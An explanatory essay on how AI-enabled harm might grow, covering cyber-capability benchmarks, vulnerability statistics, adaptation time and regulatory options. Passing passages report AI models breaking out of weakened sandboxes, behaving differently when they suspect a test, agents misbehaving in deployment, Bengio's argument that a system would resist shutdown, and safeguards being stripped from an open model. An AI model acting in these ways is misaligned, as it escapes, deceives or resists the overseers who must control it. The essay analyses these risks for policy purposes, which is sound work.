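Suppose an AI-assisted disaster has a 0.1% chance this year, and the chance quadruples every year. It reaches 0.4% after one year, 1.6% after two, 6.4% after three and 25.6% after four. Another quadrupling would give 102.4%, but a probability can't exceed 100%, so the growth has to slow.

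The expected number of disasters has no such limit. If disasters happen independently, at an average of r a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r). In the next table, r quadruples every year.

| Years from now | Expected disasters that year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.064 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 0.256 | 23% |
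| 5 | 1.024 | 64% |
| 6 | 4.096 | 98% |

The chance of at least one incident follows an S-curve, while the expected number of incidents keeps growing exponentially. The risk from recurring harms, such as fraud and data theft, can therefore keep growing long after the first case. A catastrophe that ended civilisation could happen only once, so its risk would have to level off.

These figures show why people who hold the exponential-risk view distrust a good safety record. The first four years have a 92% chance of passing without a disaster, yet the chance of a disaster is 23% in the fifth year and 64% in the sixth. But the quadrupling is only an assumption. Criminals with a model twice as capable may not do twice the damage, because they still have to choose victims and launder the money.

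### Harm that begins at a threshold

An attack with many steps fails if any step fails. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has the same chance of success at each. At 80% per step, the model completes the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% it succeeds 3% of the time, at 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 72% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

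Tests of AI hacking have shown such jumps. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a test called CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that leading models began to solve parts of it a few months later.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a sharper jump. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than its early ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. AISI tested them without their safeguards against misuse, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them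 to do.

OpenAI bases part of its safety policy on a threshold, rating a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out the Critical level for that model.

If harm begins at a threshold, a growth rate helps predict when the danger will arrive but not how bad it will be. The threshold in a test may also differ from the threshold for real harm. A model that can break into a simulated network may still fail against a real one whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

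### Attack against defence

Defenders use AI too. Suppose risk is proportional to attackers' ability divided by defenders' ability. If both abilities grow sixfold a year, the risk doesn't change. If attackers' ability grows sixfold but defenders' ability only triples, the risk doubles every year. If defenders' ability grows twelvefold instead, the risk halves every year.

If defenders always gain new abilities a fixed time after attackers do, the attackers' proportional lead stays the same. If capabilities double every five months, a five-month delay gives attackers a twofold lead, and a 15-month delay gives them an eightfold lead. The lead grows only if the delay lengthens or capabilities double faster.

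AI has also improved unevenly at cyberattacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score on evasion tasks rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The added risk may therefore be much greater for organisations with weak defences than for those with strong ones.

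### Rare extreme events

If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without one. At 2% a year, the chance is still 82%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore provide little evidence about whether the risk has doubled.

The record of losses can improve while the total risk gets worse. Suppose AI causes a thousand losses of $1 million every year and also has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Each contributes $1 billion a year to the expected loss, but a ten-year record would almost certainly contain only the small losses. If better AI then halved the small losses and doubled the chance of the disaster, recorded losses would probably fall by half, although the expected loss had risen by a quarter.

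### How fast AI is learning to attack

Cybersecurity is the best field for comparing capability with harm, because researchers measure both what AI can do and which flaws attackers use. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task for each model, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on cyber tasks at 80% reliability.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated the doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and, by February 2026, at 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which summarises a study by Lyptus Research, gives a longer doubling time for the period since 2019 but a similar one for recent models.

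| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 4.2 months |

AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The tasks are a bigger weakness. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

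The horizons also depend heavily on how much computing a model is allowed to use. When the Lyptus study gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens for tasks it had failed, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. AISI says that without its cap on computing, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

AISI also tests complete attacks on simulated networks. In one, a model that already has a foothold in a company's network must carry out 32 further steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. No defenders were trying to stop it, and AISI warns that such results do not show how well models would do against real, defended systems.

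### Flaws found, exploited and fixed

The number of software flaws published per year more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026 by 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

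VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Applied to CVE.ICU's totals, that share gives about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and about 1,370 for 2026, roughly twice as many because the total doubled.

Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports on research by Cisco's Talos unit. Published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third.

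The gap between flaws announced and flaws exploited is even wider at Microsoft. Dontje (2026) writes in *There's only so much code* that the company averaged about 100 flaws a month before June, then announced 975 in September and 1,415 in October. By Talos's count, attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws.

Google's figures are closer to VulnCheck's. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). It estimated that exploitation grew by almost 100% (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*).

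These estimates suggest that the number of exploited flaws rose by roughly 33% to 100% in a year. At AISI's February rate, the cyber time horizon grew almost sixfold a year. The two measures have different units, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that harm grows in step with capability. It fits the attack-and-defence model better. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers exploit them.

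None of these counts measures damage directly. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million computers. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now issue the official numbers that identify flaws, so the published total has grown partly for administrative reasons. The number of exploited flaws is therefore a better guide to harm than the share of published flaws that are exploited.

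A rise in published flaws can also be good news, because most were already in the software and finding them lets its makers fix them. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. But fixes also help attackers. According to Greig, Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, work out what changed, and attack anyone who has not installed it. Google found that rapid attacks of this kind drove the rise in exploitation, rather than a large number of attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker.

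Flaws have also been found faster than they have been fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) gives VulnCheck's tally of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. The tally lists 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a confirmed fix. That share may rise as maintainers work through the reports.

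Rushed repairs can also cause harm. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) says that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that Mythos had found. It also lists outages within a single week at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, and cites reporting that hasty patching may have caused them.

### Safer behaviour in tests

A more capable model can also behave more safely. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic placed models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 took unsafe actions in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2.

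The newer model did not do worse, as it should have if risk always rose with capability. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Training may have made the model safer in general, or only more careful when it suspects a test. The test scores don't show which, so records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would be better evidence.

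In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose the requests and tested its own models, and determined attackers can try again with new methods.

Lower failure rates don't guarantee fewer failures. If a model takes unsafe actions a thirteenth as often per task, but people give it thirteen times as many tasks, the number of unsafe actions stays the same. Each unsafe action could also do more damage, because the model is more capable.

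### Biological misuse and loss of control

The evidence is much thinner for biological weapons. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology extends well beyond PhD level. Predicting from this that more people will carry out biological attacks is an inference, because attacks also depend on people's intentions, materials and laboratory skills. The threshold and extreme-event models both seem relevant, since an attack might require a minimum level of help and could kill a great many people. But nobody has enough data to estimate a doubling time for the harm.

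The case for loss of control also relies on inference. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio starts from the possibility that AI will surpass people at almost every cognitive task. A system that aims to preserve itself would resist being switched off, and might try to control people or get rid of them. Someone could give it that goal on purpose, or the goal could emerge as a side effect of harmless instructions. He adds that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably behave as its developers intend. He thinks the stakes are so high that we need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

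Researchers can measure parts of this argument, such as how often present models exceed their permissions, but they can't yet test whether a far more capable system would have lasting goals of its own or could defeat human efforts to stop it. Bengio's argument would still apply if harm didn't grow exponentially, for example if the danger stayed at zero until one system crossed a threshold.

### What incident counts leave out

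A count of AI incidents might seem to avoid all this inference, but it depends on reporting:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported

If the number of actual incidents stays the same while the share reported rises from 10% to 30%, the number of recorded incidents triples. If actual incidents double while the share that companies report falls by half, the number recorded doesn't change.

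Reports can also arrive in batches. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) said that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Counting the cases by publication date would show a surge in the autumn. A company that searches its records carefully will also look more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

The reporting gap is probably largest for models that anyone can download. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed what the summary of the Lyptus study calls the first documented large-scale espionage campaign run by AI. The attackers used Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations, and Anthropic could detect this because it runs Claude on computers it controls. If attackers ran a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would have no records to check.

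A useful incident count would need a fixed definition of an incident, a measure of severity, and a figure for how much people used the systems. Even then, the count would probably rise in the first years of a new reporting rule simply because more companies had started to report.

### Time to adapt

New capabilities usually appear first in a few closely held models, which gives society some time to prepare. On the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes an "adaptation buffer" between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

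Stopping the spread of advanced AI would be difficult. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, an international inspectorate and even military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is physically hard to obtain, whereas a trained AI model is a set of files that people can copy.

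*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends more attention to adaptation, as a complement to controls on AI itself. It notes that societies have tended to adapt to the risks of new technologies over time, and defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. For cyberattacks, adapting could mean finding and fixing flaws, replacing old systems, and preparing to restore services after a successful attack.

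AISI has estimated how long the buffer lasts for hacking by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

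The length of the gap depends on the model and the test. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation that month by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly weaker than the newest frontier models. In November, Moonshot released the weights of a stronger version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, so the gap in that case was about five months.

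By then, each successful simulated attack with the openly available model also cost only about $42, and the model refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so defenders who have not finished adapting by then have to continue while attackers have the capability.

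Five months may be enough to fix a known flaw in well-maintained software, but it is too short for a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system. At AISI's February rate, the cyber time horizon would double two or three more times during that year. Defenders also need access to the best closed models to make full use of those five months, and Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos.

Buffers offer less protection against people who already have access to the newest model, such as a developer's own staff or a government customer. Theft of the weights could end the buffer early, and there might be no buffer if a system escaped its developer's control before release.

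## Why a growth forecast may justify acting early, and why it may not

Criminals may be able to download a new AI capability about five months after it first appears. A hospital can do little in that time, and a legislature can usually do even less. Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the way technology often changes faster than laws, regulators and courts can adapt. People who hold the exponential-risk view reply that lawmakers should start before the harm is visible, but lawmakers who start earlier know less about what they are regulating.

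### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this conflict in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Once those consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) and examine what he thought should follow from it.

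The dilemma arises because the process that reveals a technology's harms also makes the technology hard to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become evident only as people build it, sell it widely and come to depend on it.

Fast exponential growth makes the dilemma worse. Suppose AI will become dangerous once it reaches a certain time horizon, and a law takes three years to pass. Lawmakers then have to recognise the danger three years ahead. If the horizon doubled every ten years, it would be at 81% of the dangerous level at that point, and the problem might be easy to see. With the doubling time of 196 days that METR found for models since 2019, it would be at about 2%. With the 131 days METR found for models since 2023, it would be at 0.3%. Lawmakers who waited until the horizon reached a tenth of the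 dangerous level would have 21 months left if it doubled every 196 days, and 14 months if it doubled every 131.

Collingridge's remedies for his dilemma were mainly ways to make mistakes easier to correct, and he did not conclude that governments should try harder to predict harm. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma without engaging with these remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, and he preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that standard, AI is developing badly, because a few companies are building enormous data centres and nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights.

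### Three years of lawmaking

The table shows how much the time horizon would grow between the day lawmakers start drafting and the day the law passes.

| Time to pass the law | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Growth if it doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 2 years | 13-fold | 48-fold |
| 3 years | 48-fold | 330-fold |
| 5 years | 640-fold | 16,000-fold |

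If lawmakers began with models that could do one-hour tasks, three years later they would be regulating models that could do 48-hour tasks or 330-hour tasks (about eight working weeks), depending on the growth rate. A law that described the first models in detail would probably fit the later ones badly.

Harm need not grow 48-fold just because the time horizon does. At the past year's rate, the number of software flaws that attackers exploit would grow only 2.4-fold to eightfold over three years. If harm grew with the square root of the time horizon, it would rise sevenfold at the horizon's slower growth rate and 18-fold at its faster one. If harm began only at a threshold, it might not rise at all during those three years, or it might go from nothing to a disaster.

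The calculation also does not favour making rules early over making them quickly. At the slower rate of growth, if lawmakers start a year sooner, the law takes effect when the horizon is 3.6 times shorter. Cutting a three-year process to two years has the same effect and lets them use an extra year of evidence.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes something close to this. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate well at short notice. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and designing lawful powers all take years. A government that starts this work only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late for a measured response.

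Slow institutions can also delay benefits. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. In fields such as medicine, he worries more about regulators delaying AI's discoveries than about them overlooking its risks. The same growth forecast can therefore support both tighter rules on AI models and looser rules on some of the things people use them to invent.

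### Do institutions misjudge exponentials?

Winter and Bullock think that people are psychologically disinclined to accept what exponential growth implies, and that institutions have often reacted too late as a result.

Experiments suggest that people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked subjects to extend exponentially growing series of numbers by intuition. Most guessed far too low, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. In 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think of coronavirus cases as rising in a straight line. Correcting this mistake increased their support for social distancing.

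These experiments tested individuals' intuition. An agency with data and a spreadsheet does not have to rely on intuition, so any claim about its mistakes needs separate evidence. Winter and Bullock give two examples but no figures for the size of the error in either.

Winter and Bullock's first example is early 2020, when, they write, epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than the flu. That comparison could have been true at the time and still useless as a forecast, because a thousand infections that double every three days become a million in a month. But epidemiologists are an odd example of people overlooking exponential growth, since their standard models of a new epidemic start with it. Some experts did play down the danger, but Winter and Bullock don't show how common this was or that misunderstanding growth was the reason.

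Their second example, the official forecasts of solar power, is better. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that growth would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, a rate that multiplies a quantity by about nine in ten years. Bad luck is unlikely to explain an error made repeatedly and always in the same direction. Psychology may not explain it either, because the agency's main scenarios projected the effects of policies that governments had adopted or announced, and governments went on to adopt more. Still, anyone who planned around those scenarios planned for too little solar power. The agency also had time to notice its error because solar power took about three years to double, whereas AI's time horizon has been doubling in months.

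The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* applies the same diagnosis to AI, calling people's repeated underestimation of its progress "exponential blindness". Evidence from 2026 gives this some support, because Cotra's forecast and the long-run trend were both too low. But the phrase does not distinguish people who fail to understand exponential growth from people who understand it and have a reason to think it will stop. A reply to the second group has to address their reason, such as an expected shortage of chips.

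People can also trust a trend too much. In a preview of their essay, Winter and Bullock gave Japan as an example. By the 1980s Japan's economy looked set to overtake the United States', according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Capitalism Stopped Working in Japan* (2025), and people everywhere wondered whether Japan had found a better model of growth. The bubble burst in the early 1990s, and decades of stagnation followed. Winter and Bullock cited economists who partly blame the end of the boom on over-investment by people who expected it to continue.

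The version dated 20 April 2026 omits Japan, which is a pity, because both remaining examples support the same conclusion. Even with Japan, a few chosen cases can't show whether institutions more often wrongly doubt exponential trends or wrongly trust them. To find out, someone would have to list the trends that looked exponential at some past date, regardless of how they ended, and count how many continued.

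### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

Even a correct growth forecast does not settle what to do, because AI's benefits may grow along with its dangers. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024).

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how productive that technology has become. For example, they reason that better AI writes more persuasive disinformation. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

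In the main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

A planner who wants the most output, minus damage, should let a sector adopt the new technology when

New − Old > μλη × [Old/(ρ − g_old) + (δ − 1) × New/(ρ − g_new)]

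New and Old are a sector's yearly output with each technology, and g_new and g_old are their growth rates. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The damage is δ times the sector's output, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The square brackets contain the value of everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. The first term covers the output it could have had from the old technology, and the second covers the amount by which damage exceeds the output of the new one.

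Faster growth makes the new technology pull ahead sooner, which favours adoption. But it also makes lasting damage count for more, which weighs against it, because that damage is divided by ρ − g_new, the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss counts for 71 times its first-year value if growth is 2.6% a year, and 500 times if growth is 3.8%.

In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors would be stuck. The equations then give these paths for the share of sectors that should have adopted, as long as no disaster has happened.

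| Years from the start | Chance that a disaster is coming | Adoption with 2.6% growth | Adoption with 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

In this model, faster growth speeds up adoption very slightly at first and then delays it by many years. The planner weighs expected gains against expected losses, with no special aversion to risk. Waiting is worthwhile because it brings information and adoption may be impossible to undo.

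The result depends on damage growing in proportion to the technology and exceeding its output. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if the damage is smaller than the output (δ below 1), faster growth calls for faster adoption. The same would be true if the damage were large but fixed, because the output of a stuck sector would eventually outgrow it. The result also depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better, however bad the disaster.

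In the model, if damage grows in proportion to a technology's capability, exceeds the benefits and can't be undone, then rapid improvement doesn't justify rapid adoption, as people usually infer it does. But the evidence on cyberattacks doesn't fit the assumption of proportional damage, and nobody has the data to test it for biological weapons or loss of control. The model therefore can't show that fast AI progress calls for slow adoption.

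The model's numbers can't be used as a timetable for AI. The model works only if the technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, here 4% a year, so it can't accommodate METR's 3.6-fold annual growth. It also has a planner decide when every sector adopts the technology, but criminals will use AI without permission. And it assumes that learning proceeds at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. If people mostly discover AI's dangers by using it, they will learn little during a long delay, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that trials in a few sectors might then be worthwhile. They add that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

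Another of their results holds however fast AI grows. Companies adopt the new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes, and they may adopt it first in the wrong places. For example, disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

### Legal arguments that need no growth curve

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt thinks AI could cause black swans, Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He thinks the market won't prevent them, because developers are racing one another and, here too, most of the harm would fall on other people. He cites an estimate that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety.

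Kolt gives three reasons to act before the harm occurs. Prevention can be much cheaper than repair. It also preserves choices, since a society that avoids a disaster can still change its rules later. And no payment can make up for some harms. He imagines attackers who exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control air traffic, kill as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001, and set off a war.

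Kolt describes progress in AI as erratic, with abilities that appear suddenly and surprise even developers. His case for acting early does not require capability to double at regular intervals. It would be weaker if progress followed a smooth curve, because regulators could then predict more of what was coming.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that governments should go beyond preparation and regulate AI as a technology, requiring official approval before a system is developed or released, instead of regulating only particular uses such as lending or hiring. A general-purpose model has too many uses for lawmakers to cover one at a time, and users can change it. They describe an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to strip the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model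 gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

Arbel and colleagues argue against relying on courts to deal with harm after it happens, because courts have too few resources, victims often can't trace an AI's harm to anyone in particular, and penalties may come late and be too small to deter. Some mistakes also happen before a system has any users. In one OpenAI training run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the output people liked least. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The model produced sexually explicit text, but the same mistake in a far more capable system could be more serious.

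Both articles use maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. Suppose that strict rules would gain 50 if AI turned out to be safe and lose 10 if it turned out to be dangerous, while light rules would gain 100 or lose 1,000. Maximin favours strict rules, because losing 10 is better than losing 1,000. Someone who knew the probabilities and compared average results would choose light rules if the chance of danger were below about 5%.

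Maximin ignores probabilities, so it suits cases in which nobody can estimate them. Kolt reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it is generally a poor guide to policy but vital in some such cases. A confident forecast of AI capability, such as Amodei's 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, doesn't supply a probability of harm, so a person could be confident about the growth and still have a reason to use maximin. Someone who could estimate the probability of harm as well should weigh costs and benefits in the ordinary way.

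Maximin also cannot settle the choice if both policies could end in catastrophe. Winter and Bullock point out that AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would probably continue their research if democracies restricted theirs. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency, and that later generations could still choose to speed up. But relaxing the rules would help little if they had already prevented anyone from building the system the emergency requires, and speeding up later would not help people who would have lived longer with an earlier cure.

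The table sorts the arguments for acting before harm by whether they depend on a growth forecast.

| Argument | Needs a growth forecast? |
|---|---|
| Compensation can't undo a catastrophe | No |
| Companies don't pay for all the harm they cause | No |
| Courts are slow and can't always trace the harm | No, though fast growth strengthens it |
| Governments should choose the policy with the best worst case | No |
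| A law takes so long that it will be out of date | Yes |
| Faster growth calls for slower adoption | Yes, and harm must grow in proportion |

The arguments for early regulation that don't rely on a forecast don't show when to act. They applied in 2015, and they apply to any technology that might cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers have limited time, and they can use a growth forecast to decide which danger to deal with first and to estimate how long they have.

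### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free by default to develop and use new technologies. He thinks government should enforce existing laws and help industries agree on voluntary standards. In his view, society learns what a technology is good and bad for by trying it, and regulators can't know this in advance. He also argues that policy based on worst-case scenarios may prevent the best outcomes.

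Thierer can cite good examples from history. Many people credit the growth of the internet to the American government's decision to leave it largely alone. Winter and Bullock, who disagree with him about AI, accept that strict rules on nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels.

Trial and error works best when errors are small and correctable. Thierer's own 2018 Technology Liberation Front post, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, compares controlling an established technology to putting a genie back in its bottle. If that is right, some errors will be very hard to correct.

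Winter and Bullock reply that his position usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, however much they value free markets. This is a good answer for AI systems with weapon-like capabilities, but it hardly applies to software that sorts job applications. It also relies on Winter and Bullock's undefended assumption that within ten years AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. They need this only to be a real possibility, which is easier to accept than a particular growth curve.

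Complying with early rules also costs money and may discourage useful research. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Winter and Bullock estimate that one American proposal for reporting to the government would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. A licensing system would cost far more.

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even if a given measure has a 95% chance of wasting the money. That follows only if the measure would bring an enormous benefit in the other 5% of cases, because the government could instead spend the money on vaccines or flood defences. Preparation can also be dangerous, because officials may use new powers badly. Winter and Bullock believe the American government has already abused emergency powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic, so they don't recommend expanding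 them. Their main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, which offers less protection if those politicians are the ones abusing the power.

Rules can entrench large firms too. A compliance cost of $5 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but this becomes less safe over time, because the price of a fixed level of AI performance is falling so fast that exempt companies may soon be able to build what only the largest can build today. The economist Jón Daníelsson warned that a single regulator tends to share the goals of established firms, and Kolt takes up his suggestion that several regulators compete. That might help newcomers, though companies could seek out the most lenient regulator.

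The most damaging objection is that early rules may address the wrong risks. In 1992, the United States passed a law to control home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei describes a similar problem at his company, Anthropic. He writes that if Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own voluntary safety policy.

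The 95% figure is an impression, not a measurement, but it comes from someone who wants more regulation and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. If it is roughly right, companies under such a list would spend about twenty dollars for each dollar of useful safety work. Anthropic can rewrite its policy when it finds a mistake, while a legislature may need years to amend a law.

Amodei first proposed disclosure rules to address this problem, because lawmakers could use them to learn where the risks were. He now wants mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. For cyberattacks, he can cite what Claude Mythos Preview did. But he writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. For those dangers he still relies on a forecast,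 so his warning about rigid lists still applies.

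## What different forecasts imply for the design of rules

A rigid list of safety requirements goes out of date sooner under some forecasts than others. If AI improves at a steady exponential rate, lawmakers can regulate in stages and use what they learn from each stage to design the next. A takeoff lasting months might leave time for only one stage. People who expect AI's effects to spread slowly tend to put less weight on restricting models and more on strengthening the targets attackers might use them against. Each of these forecasts has laws or bills that match it, although most of the American ones were still proposals in December 2026.

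### Disclosure first, then testing

Amodei proposes regulating AI in stages. In the first stage, developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Anthropic backed laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois. In the second stage, which Amodei thinks is now due, an outside tester examines every model above a compute threshold for his four risks, and the government can block or reverse its release. He bases this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. The testers could be officials, or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block releases only over the four risks, with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to guard their models' weights against theft.

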